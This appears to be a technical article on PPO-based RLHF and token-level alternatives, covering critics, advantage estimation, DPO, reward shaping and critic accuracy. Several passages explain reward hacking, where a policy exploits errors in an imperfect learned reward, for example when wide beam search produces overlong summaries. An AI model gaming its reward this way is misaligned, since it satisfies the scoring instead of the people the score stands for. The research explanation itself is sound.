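# Token-level reinforcement learning as an alternative to PPO-based RLHF

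## How PPO trains a language model on preferences, and what token-level means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people rate higher. People, or a model used in their place, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second model learns from these comparisons to score any response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The best-known early systems, including the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT, made this adjustment with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes a model in small, bounded steps.

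A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The response gets a single score after the last token, but training has to raise or lower the probability of every token. The problem of working out which tokens contributed to the score is called credit assignment. Some recent methods give each token its own reward. Others derive a target for each token from another model, or divide the response's score among its tokens. Researchers usually present these methods as alternatives to PPO or as fixes for it.

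PPO already updates the model token by token, so newer token-level methods do not differ from it in that respect. PPO also trains a separate model, the critic, for credit assignment. The learned reward, however, is a single score for the whole response, placed on the last token. The important comparison is between PPO's critic and whatever a token-level method uses in its place or alongside it.

### From comparisons to a score

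Given a prompt $x$, the model in training, called the policy, generates a response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ of $T$ tokens. It gives each possible next token a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens already written. Training normally starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. A frozen copy of this model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is kept throughout training.

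The preference data consist of triples $(x,y^w,y^l)$: a prompt, the response that the annotator preferred and the one that lost. To turn these into scores, nearly everyone assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, give the usual form:

$$P(y^1\succ y^2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^1)-r(x,y^2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

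Here $r$ is the score. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. The probability of winning depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it, which will matter for DPO below.

The reward model is a network that learns $r$ by making the observed choices as probable as possible, that is, by minimising

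$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big)\big]$$

Nothing in this loss refers to individual tokens. The annotator judged two finished texts, and the model learned to score finished texts.

The training goal for the policy is then a high score with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

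Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The divergence is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. Zhong and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. A policy trained only to maximize the score tends to find responses that score high but read badly, which is called reward hacking. The penalty also keeps the optimal policy random. Without it, the optimal policy would give the same top-scoring response to a prompt every time.

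### What PPO does with the score

PPO works in rounds. In each round the current policy, call it $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then needs a reward at every step, a step being a token, and the usual open-source implementations build one as follows:

$$k_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad r_t=\begin{cases}-\beta k_t & t<T\\ r(x,y)-\beta k_T & t=T\end{cases}$$

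Here $s_t=(x,y_{<t})$ is the text so far, and $k_t$ is how much higher the policy's log-probability for the token is than the reference model's.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, write the same thing as a list, $[-KL_1,-KL_2,\dots,R-KL_n]$. The learned score $R$ appears only in the last entry, but the KL penalties give even ordinary PPO a token-level reward of a sort. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.25, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07. A token gets a small bonus if the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. The sum of these penalties over a response, averaged over many responses, equals the penalty in the training goal, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

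A common variant, used in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. It estimates the penalty for each token as $\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$, which is never negative. Every reward before the last token is then zero.

Next comes the critic, also called the value model. It reads the prompt and a partial response and predicts how much reward is still to come if the current policy finishes the text. Engineers usually build it from the starting model or from the reward model, replacing the layer that outputs word probabilities with one that outputs a single number. It learns by regression on what actually happened:

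$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t}\tfrac12\big(V_\phi(s_t)-G_t\big)^2\right]$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from position $t$ to the end.

The reward model and the critic both output scores, but the reward model scores a whole answer, while the critic predicts how much reward remains from a given point, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The reward model stays fixed during training so that the target doesn't change. The critic has to keep learning because its predictions concern the current policy, which keeps changing, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out. Training the critic takes considerable memory. For a policy of 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic and its optimizer at 112 GB, which doubles the memory needed for training.

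PPO uses the critic to compute an advantage for each token: how much better things turned out than expected. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) does this in two stages. It first takes the surprise at each step,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

and then adds up the surprises from that step onwards, with weights that shrink:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

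The discount factor $\gamma$ is nearly always 1 in RLHF. The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda=0$, only the immediate change in the critic's prediction counts, so any error in the critic goes straight into the update. At $\lambda=1$, the sum reduces to $G_t-V(s_t)$, the actual outcome minus the prediction. This estimate is free of the critic's bias but includes all the randomness in what the policy writes next.

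Finally, the update. Let $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ be the factor by which a token's probability has changed since the round began. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a usual setting, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing down the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. This limits how much one noisy batch can damage the policy. After a pass or two over the batch, the policy generates new responses for the next round.

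### One action or many

The literature describes text generation in two ways. In the bandit view, the prompt is the context, the entire response is a single action, and the response receives one reward. In the token-level Markov decision process (MDP), the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, so the current state and action fully determine the next state. The process ends at a special end-of-text token.

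Standard RLHF mixes the two views. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call it a contradiction that the reward belongs to a bandit while the value function and the optimisation work per token. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is one reason PPO underperforms in open-source implementations. However, both views describe the same model and goal, and for a given response-level score and KL penalty, the best policy is the same under both. They differ in what a learning algorithm can use to find that policy.

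"Token-level" can therefore refer to at least four separate parts of the training procedure:

| Part | Token-level version | Sequence-level version | PPO in RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A learned score for each token | One score for the response | One score on the last token, plus a KL penalty on each |
| Advantage | A separate number for each token | One number copied to every token | Separate, from the critic |
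| Probability ratio inside the clip | One ratio per token | The product of the ratios over the response | One per token |
| Averaging of the loss | Every token in the batch weighs the same | Every response weighs the same | A sum over tokens in the formula above |

Computing the ratio per token rather than per response changes the algorithm a good deal. Suppose each token in a 200-token response has become 1% more likely. Every token-level ratio is 1.01, which is within the clip range, but the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3, which is far outside it. The averaging method also matters when responses differ in length. If the loss first averages within each response, a token in a 50-token answer has ten times the weight of a token in a 500-token answer. If it pools all tokens, the 500-token answer as a whole has ten times the weight of the 50-token one.

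These choices are largely independent. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and gives every token in a response the same advantage, but keeps PPO's token-level ratio. A paper that reports a gain from "token-level" training may have changed only one of these choices, so it helps to check which one.

### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, avoids both the separate reward model and the sampling. Many of the token-level methods build on it, so its derivation is useful to have. It starts from the bandit view, where the KL-penalised goal has an exact solution:

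$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, tilts them towards high-scoring responses, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it runs over every possible response. But solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

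and the awkward term depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting the policy in place of the score in the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

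Training on this loss widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, each measured relative to the reference model. It uses no critic and no explicit credit assignment. But the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so each token contributes its own term, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which several later methods treat as a reward for that token. PPO subtracts the same expression as a penalty, but computes it with the current policy instead of a DPO-trained model.

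### A response with one bad token

PPO can already trace a failure to a particular token, as a small example shows. Suppose a policy writes a five-token response that receives a reward of 0, where a good response would have received 1, and there is no discounting or KL term. The critic's estimates of the chance of success before each token are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.1 once the third token is written, so the third token is where the response went wrong.

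| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the token | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | −0.537 | −0.566 | −0.490 | −0.095 | −0.100 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| One advantage for the whole response | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

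The row for $\lambda=0$ is the change in the critic's prediction at each token, with the final reward of 0 used as the last prediction. The row for $\lambda=0.95$ is computed backwards from the last token. Each advantage is the token's entry in the $\lambda=0$ row plus 0.95 times the next token's advantage. For the third token that is $-0.4+0.95\times(-0.095)=-0.490$.

At $\lambda=0$ the critic identifies the bad token. The five numbers add up to −0.6, the value that the last row gives every token. An accurate critic therefore already divides the response's result among its tokens, without any token-level reward.

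At $\lambda=1$, the tokens after the mistake receive only a small penalty because the critic's value estimate was already low by then, but the two tokens before it, which did not cause the failure, receive a slightly larger penalty than the mistake itself. This evens out over many samples. Of the responses that share the same first token, six in ten succeed and give that token an advantage of +0.4, while four in ten fail and give it −0.6, so the average is zero. Using a single advantage for the whole response is also noisy rather than wrong on average. However, each prompt gets only a handful of samples, which is too few for the noise to average out.

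A useless critic might instead output 0.6 at every token of the same response. At $\lambda=0$ the advantages become 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.6, so the last token gets the whole penalty even though the error was elsewhere. At $\lambda=1$ every token gets −0.6, so PPO becomes equivalent to the response-wide method but uses twice the memory. Whether token-level rewards can improve on PPO therefore depends heavily on how good critics are in practice.

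### How good critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues provide the fullest measurements, using mathematics problems where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their method relies on the fact that a model can resume from any point in a response when given the text up to that point. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy complete it 256 times and took the share of correct answers. They then compared the critic's prediction with that share at each reasoning step.

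For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the critic did poorly, often giving high values to partial solutions that were almost certain to fail and low values to ones that were almost certain to succeed. If a prediction counts as correct when it falls within 0.05 of the measured value, the critic's accuracy started low and rose slowly to about 65%. The measured values are themselves noisy. For a solution with an even chance of success, 256 trials give a standard error of about 0.03, so even a perfect critic would be marked wrong roughly one time in ten. The critic's errors grew towards the end of the solution. The paper suggests that the critic may rely on memory for openings, which resemble the training data, whereas later steps are more varied.

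A harsher test measured only how well the critic ranked steps. The policy wrote five possible next steps from the same starting point, and the critic had to pick the one with the highest true value. For most of training, its accuracy was close to chance, which is one in five. A critic like this would not reliably identify the third token in the example above.

The same critics still scored well on the standard check, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in values that the predictions capture. It lay between 0.7 and 0.9. A possible explanation is that much of the variation lies between problems, so a critic that can tell an easy problem from a hard one will explain a lot of it without identifying which step went wrong. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that at $\lambda=1$, explained variance directly measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages. Reducing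 that variance is the critic's role as a baseline and may be all it needs to do at $\lambda=1$, but explained variance does not measure whether it can find the bad step.

Later results fit this reading fairly well. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) is the main evidence in the critic's favour. In that paper, a well-trained PPO critic separates correct from incorrect responses with an AUC of up to 0.96, where AUC is the chance that a random correct response gets a higher value than a random incorrect one. When both responses answer the same problem, the AUC drops to between 0.765 and 0.842, depending on how long the critic had trained. That is still far better than guessing, and well above the 0.583 from betting on the shorter response. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), also on mathematics, an ordinary critic's error again generally grows from the start of the response to the end. At the final position,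 the ordinary critic ranks pairs correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 94% for a critic with access to extra information.

Choosing between next steps is even harder. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested whether an ordinary critic could pick the best of several candidate continuations of a solution. It succeeded 60.4% of the time with two candidates, 38.8% with four and 20.4% with eight, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% for guessing. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports an experiment that froze the policy and trained only the critic. The critic's values degenerated to the average reward of the group of responses, as in the example of the flat critic.

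It is less clear why critics struggle. Shan and colleagues argue that the task may be too hard for a single forward pass. A transformer does a fixed amount of sequential computation before it outputs a number, and theory suggests that some value functions need more, however large the network. Consistent with this, their critics had nearly the same error at every size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. But the error also varied sharply between random seeds. Limited expressiveness alone is unlikely to cause that, so training difficulties probably contribute too.

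VinePPO, introduced by Kazemnejad and colleagues, tests whether better value estimates produce a better policy. It replaces the critic with nine fresh completions from each reasoning step and uses their average reward as the value. It beat PPO on both mathematics datasets and with both models tested. On MATH, it reached PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer training steps for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times fewer for the 7-billion one. Each step took longer, but total time was still 3.0 and 1.5 times less. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to better value estimates, on the grounds that everything else was the same. However, the advantage calculation also changed. Their PPO ran at $\lambda=1$, the best setting in a search from 0.95 to 1, while VinePPO uses the difference between successive values, which is the $\lambda=0$ row of the example. Accurate values make that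 row safe to use, so the gain still depends on accuracy in a sense, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. VinePPO is also not strictly token-level, because it gives all the tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage.

Shan and colleagues had the critic reason in writing before giving a value from 0 to 10. The resulting policy averaged 51.9% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic and 50.2% for GRPO, which has no critic. The reasoning critic therefore brought a modest gain over the ordinary one, which brought almost none over GRPO, and it used about 2.1 times as much compute per iteration as PPO.

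The same paper argues for repairing the critic instead of adding token rewards. The critic's value is a baseline, which leaves the goal of training unchanged, whereas a flawed token reward changes the goal and encourages reward hacking. This is a good argument at $\lambda=1$, but at lower settings an inaccurate critic pushes individual updates in the wrong direction, even though the stated goal stays the same.

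How much of this carries over to preferences is uncertain. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes the quality of PPO's token-level baselines in RLHF as still debated. The value of a chat response might be easier to track than that of a proof, because a response usually gets a little better or worse as it goes, whereas a single wrong step can ruin a proof. A critic for RLHF can also be initialized as a copy of the reward model, which gives it some information about people's preferences from the start. However, the reward score is itself learned and noisy.

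Measurements on preference data are scarce, and the one that bears most directly on the matter comes from the authors of a competing method. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, propose to train a value model once on the preference data, freeze it, and use it in place of PPO's critic. They compared the two on held-out data:

| Test data | Base model | PPO's critic | Pretrained value model |
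|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | 57.6% | 64.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3 8B | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral 7B | 53.8% | 60.8% |

If these accuracies are the shares of response pairs ranked correctly, as seems likely, guessing would score 50% and PPO's critic is not far above that. But the comparison appears to score whole responses, so it is weak evidence of whether the critic can find a bad sentence inside one. PPO's critic also learned only from its own policy's writing, while UltraFeedback contains responses by many models, and Huang and colleagues observe that such a critic predicts best for text its policy would write. The critic may therefore have worked reasonably well during training despite its low score here. The trained policies' benchmark scores are another reason for caution. Starting from the Llama 3 8B base model,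 the new method scored 11.8 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard and PPO scored 11.7, though the gap was wider from instruction-tuned models (39.2 against 36.3 for Llama 3 8B).

The test Kazemnejad and colleagues ran on mathematics would be more conclusive, and it could be applied to chat because it doesn't require a correct answer. One could cut chat responses after each sentence, have the policy complete them a few hundred times from each cut, score the results with the reward model, and compare the average score with the critic's value at that point.

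## Whether a reward for each token adds information to a preference over responses

PPO's critic often fails to identify the token where a response went wrong. One remedy is to give every token its own reward, which leaves the critic less to estimate. But most methods that do this compute the rewards from annotators' comparisons of whole responses, so the rewards can't contain any information about people's preferences that isn't in those comparisons. They can still make learning easier, and they can add assumptions, good or bad, about how to divide a score among tokens.

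### The token reward inside the optimal policy

DPO's loss contains a term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each token. Rafailov and colleagues worked out what this term measures when the policy is optimal.

Let $r(s_t,y_t)$ be the reward for a token, where the token rewards in a response sum to its score $r(x,y)$. In ordinary RLHF, every token reward except the last is zero. Let $V^*(s)$ be the optimal value of a partial response $s$, which is the highest expected reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy can collect from that point on. PPO's critic estimates the same kind of value for the current policy. $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended.

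Choosing a single token is a small version of the problem that DPO solves for a whole response. The solution has the same form, but the tilt is towards tokens whose own reward plus the optimal value of the text they lead to is high:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

These probabilities have to sum to one, which determines the value at $s_t$:

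$$V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,y)+V^*(s_t\oplus y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $s_t\oplus y$ is the text so far with $y$ appended. One can therefore compute $V^*$ backwards from the end of the response. Taking the logarithm of the policy equation gives the identity:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

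The log-ratio for a token is its own reward plus the change it makes in the optimal value. Over a whole response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x)$$

The constant $V^*(x)$ depends only on the prompt and equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, the term that cancels in the derivation of DPO. Zhong and colleagues derived the same sum independently, and their version shows that it would include an extra term if the next state were partly random. Appending a token to a text is deterministic, so that term is zero. It would reappear in a conversation where a user replies halfway through.

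### Two tokens worked through

Suppose a response has two tokens, each either "a" or "b". The reference model picks each token at random, and $\beta$ is 1. The response "aa" gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.

After "a", the optimal value is $\log(\tfrac12e^{1}+\tfrac12e^{0})=0.620$. After "b", no reward is possible, so the value is 0. At the start, the value is $\log(\tfrac12e^{0.620}+\tfrac12e^{0})=0.357$. The token rewards follow from the identity.

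| Response | Score | Reward for token 1 | Reward for token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.643 |
| ab | 0 | 0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| ba | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| bb | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

The token rewards in each response add up to its score minus 0.357, as expected. The opening "a" gets a reward of 0.263 even in "ab", because it is the right first token, and the "b" that follows gets the whole penalty. In "ba" and "bb", the first token gets the whole penalty and the second gets zero, because the second token can no longer change the score. These rewards assign credit well, and they come entirely from a score on finished responses. The optimal policy writes "aa" about 48% of the time, compared with 25% for the reference model.

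An ordinary token can have a slightly negative reward. Under the reference model, the first token's reward averages $(0.263-0.357)/2$, or about −0.05. Rafailov and colleagues show that this average is never positive, because it equals minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. They use this to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of even the preferred responses.

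### Reward shaping and the critic

The identity has a form that reinforcement learning researchers have long known as potential-based reward shaping. One picks a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for every state and replaces the reward with

$$r'(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding the change in a potential function $\Phi$ to the reward at each step leaves the best policy unchanged. In text generation, if the potential is zero at the end of every response, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt $x$. The differences in total reward between responses to the same prompt therefore don't change. The log-ratio reward is the case $\Phi=V^*$, where $V^*$ is the optimal value function.

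That potential is the most useful one because it makes the optimal value of the shaped problem zero at every state, so the best policy can be found from the immediate rewards without planning. In the example, the opening "a" receives its full credit immediately. But nobody knows $V^*$ or $\pi^*$ before solving the problem. Zhong and colleagues use a DPO-trained model in place of $\pi^*$, so the token reward is only as good as that model.

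Shaping also turns out to do the same work as PPO's critic. Suppose that the critic is accurate for the current policy and there is no discounting. After shaping, the reward still to come from a state $s$ is lower by $\Phi(s)$, so an accurate critic outputs $V(s)-\Phi(s)$. The surprise at each step is then

$$\delta'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)+\big[V(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[V(s_t)-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\delta_t$$

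If the critic is accurate, the potential cancels out of the advantage estimate, so PPO makes the same update with or without the token rewards, at any setting of $\lambda$. The token rewards can help only where the critic is wrong.

Where the critic is wrong, token rewards can help a lot. In the five-token response from the previous section, the true chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.1 at the third token, and a flat critic missed the drop. If the potential equalled the true chance of success, the third token would receive a reward of −0.4. The remaining shaped reward would average zero from every state, so a critic that output zero everywhere would be correct. In this sense, a token reward is a second estimate of the value the critic is trained to predict, usually learned from different data.

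Subtracting the old value is essential, but some methods for training models to reason don't do it. They reward each step with its estimated chance of success, which is a value rather than a change in value. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this can lead to a policy well short of the best one, whereas the advantage under any policy is safe to use as a reward.

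In a variation on the two-token example, suppose "aa" and "ab" both score 0.8, "ba" scores 1 and "bb" scores 0. If we ignore the KL penalty and estimate values with random completions, the value is 0.65 at the start, 0.8 after "a" and 0.5 after "b". If each token's reward is the value after it, the total is $0.8+0.8=1.6$ for "aa" and $0.5+1=1.5$ for "ba", so training favours "aa" even though "ba" scores higher. If each token's reward is the change in value, the totals are 0.15 for "aa" and 0.35 for "ba", which restores the correct order and matches the 0.2 difference in their scores.

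Jia and colleagues' guarantee for advantages allows for errors in the estimates, but the possible loss grows with the length of the response. Errors cancel only if they are differences of a potential. If a learned reward is too high by 0.01 for every token of a certain style, a 500-token response in that style gains 5 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model is enough to win 99% of comparisons against an equally good response.

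### Many token rewards fit the same labels

The log-ratio is only one of infinitely many ways to split the scores in the two-token example. Each row below produces the same preferences.

| Choice of token reward | "aa" | "ab" |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the last token | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Log-ratio of the optimal policy | 0.263, 0.380 | 0.263, −0.620 |
| Advantage under random completion | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, −0.5 |
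| Arbitrary potential of 3 after "a" | 3, −2 | 3, −3 |

In every row, "aa" scores one point higher than "ab", so no number of preference labels could distinguish the rows. However, the last row assigns a reward of −2 to the second token of the only good response.

For text, if two token rewards agree on the total for every response, they differ only by shaping and so share the same best policy. This is because the running sum of the differences between them, taken at each partial response, starts and ends at zero and satisfies the definition of a potential. If the totals differ by a constant for each prompt, the argument still works after subtracting the constant.

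Perfect preference data would therefore determine the best policy but not how to divide credit among the tokens. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes a similar situation for random rewards. Comparisons based on expected returns can't distinguish two reward distributions with the same mean, but this does little harm because most uses of a reward depend only on the mean. The choice of potential matters more in practice, because an algorithm with an inaccurate critic responds to each token's immediate reward.

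With unlimited data, DPO does pick one row of the table, the second. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a log-ratio can represent every set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows for token rewards. Because a model's next-token probabilities must sum to one, an arbitrary potential cannot be added to the log-ratio. The form of the model therefore determines the row, since the annotators' choices are equally consistent with the others.

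With limited data, only experiments can show how a DPO model divides credit among tokens. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38 thousand to 250 thousand and an entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, including between the two errors. This is encouraging, but it is a hand-picked example, and they call it qualitative.

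A second experiment in the same paper looked for better summaries with beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends those the model finds most probable. According to the identity, beam search on an optimal policy also searches for high reward net of the KL penalty. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% compared with one beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, a sign that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

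### The claim of an exponential advantage

Zhong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect much more from token rewards. In their Proposition 3.2, a learner searches for the best response to one prompt, where each response has $H$ tokens and each position has $A$ possible tokens. The score of a response is the logarithm of the probability that a powerful language model, such as GPT-4, gives it. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the probability that the same model gives that token after the text before it, so the token rewards sum to the score.

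The judge gives at least one response a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more, so a smaller $\xi$ means that its probabilities are more concentrated. The number $\xi$ never needs to exceed $H$, because at least one of the $A^H$ responses must have a probability of $A^{-H}$ or more. It should be far smaller for a confident judge.

According to the proposition, finding the best response takes $A^H$ samples if the learner receives only the score of each response it tries, but $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ samples are enough if it receives the token rewards. With $A=10$, $H=20$ and $\xi=3$, that is $10^{20}$ samples compared with $10^4$.

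The proof relies on pruning the tree of possible responses. The probability of a partial response can only fall as it gets longer. Once it drops below $A^{-\xi}$, no continuation can be the best response, so the learner can discard them all. Token rewards show the learner where the drop occurs, so a single failed attempt may rule out a large part of the tree. A learner that sees only the response's total score can't locate the drop, so it can rule out only that response.

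The proof seems to slightly undercount the places where the learner may have to stop. It bounds the total by $A^{\xi+1}$, but that many can occur at each position. With $\xi=0$, one response has probability 1 and the bound is 10 tries, but the learner may have to try nine wrong tokens at each of 20 positions, which takes 180. Multiplying the bound by $H$ fixes this. The example then needs up to 200,000 samples instead of 10,000, which is still negligible next to $10^{20}$.

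A more serious problem is that the proposition's token-reward case gives the learner the judge's exact log-probability for every token it writes. Preference labels over whole responses don't provide these values, and as the table of equivalent rewards showed, even unlimited labels don't determine them. The proposition shows that true token rewards would be valuable if someone had them, but it doesn't cover token rewards estimated from response-level labels.

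The $10^{20}$ figure is also far from realistic, because it assumes that the score of one response gives no information about any other, so the learner must try them all. A real policy generalises between similar texts, and it starts from a reference model that already writes sensible text.

Zhong and colleagues also give a guarantee for learning from preference pairs, assuming that the token reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights in every context. The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from comparisons of whole responses and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. The resulting policy approaches the best one as the amount of data grows, if the data cover the kind of text the best policy produces.

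This assumption makes it possible to divide credit among tokens. If an insult lowers the score by the same amount wherever it appears, a regression can estimate that amount from enough comparisons between responses with and without insults. If a word's effect depends on everything before it, such comparisons no longer reveal the effect. A neural reward model falls somewhere between these two cases, and how well it divides credit depends on how far its generalisations hold.

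### An unbiased gradient from response scores

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite position, that token rewards are unnecessary. It assumes that each token has a true but unknown reward, and that a response's score is the sum of these rewards. Under this assumption, it proves that the score alone gives an unbiased estimate, one that is correct on average, of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the expected reward fastest.

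The argument is brief. In the exact gradient, each token's log-probability is weighted by the rewards from that token onwards:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}r_k\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The rewards for earlier tokens are already fixed when the policy chooses $y_t$. Adding them to the weight doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to one, so an amount added equally for every token contributes zero on average. With the earlier rewards included, the weight is the total score, and the individual token rewards no longer appear in the formula.

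This is a persuasive argument against the assumption that a single score at the end must give the wrong training signal for earlier tokens. It holds wherever the score is placed, and whether or not the "true" reward was spread over the text. He et al. conclude that PPO and the simpler algorithms without a critic can all model token-level information. However, they only require an algorithm's gradient to be unbiased, which is a weak requirement because giving every token in a response the same weight satisfies it.

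The theorem does not cover how much a single estimate varies around the correct average. The two-token example, with its original reward of 1 for "aa", shows the difference. The table below gives each response's contribution to the gradient for the first token when the policy still chooses at random and the KL penalty is left out. The gradient is with respect to the model's raw score for "a", so the weight is multiplied by ½ if the first token was "a" and by −½ if it was "b".

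| Weight on the first token | aa | ab | ba | bb | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response's score | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| Score minus the average, 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Exact change in value | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

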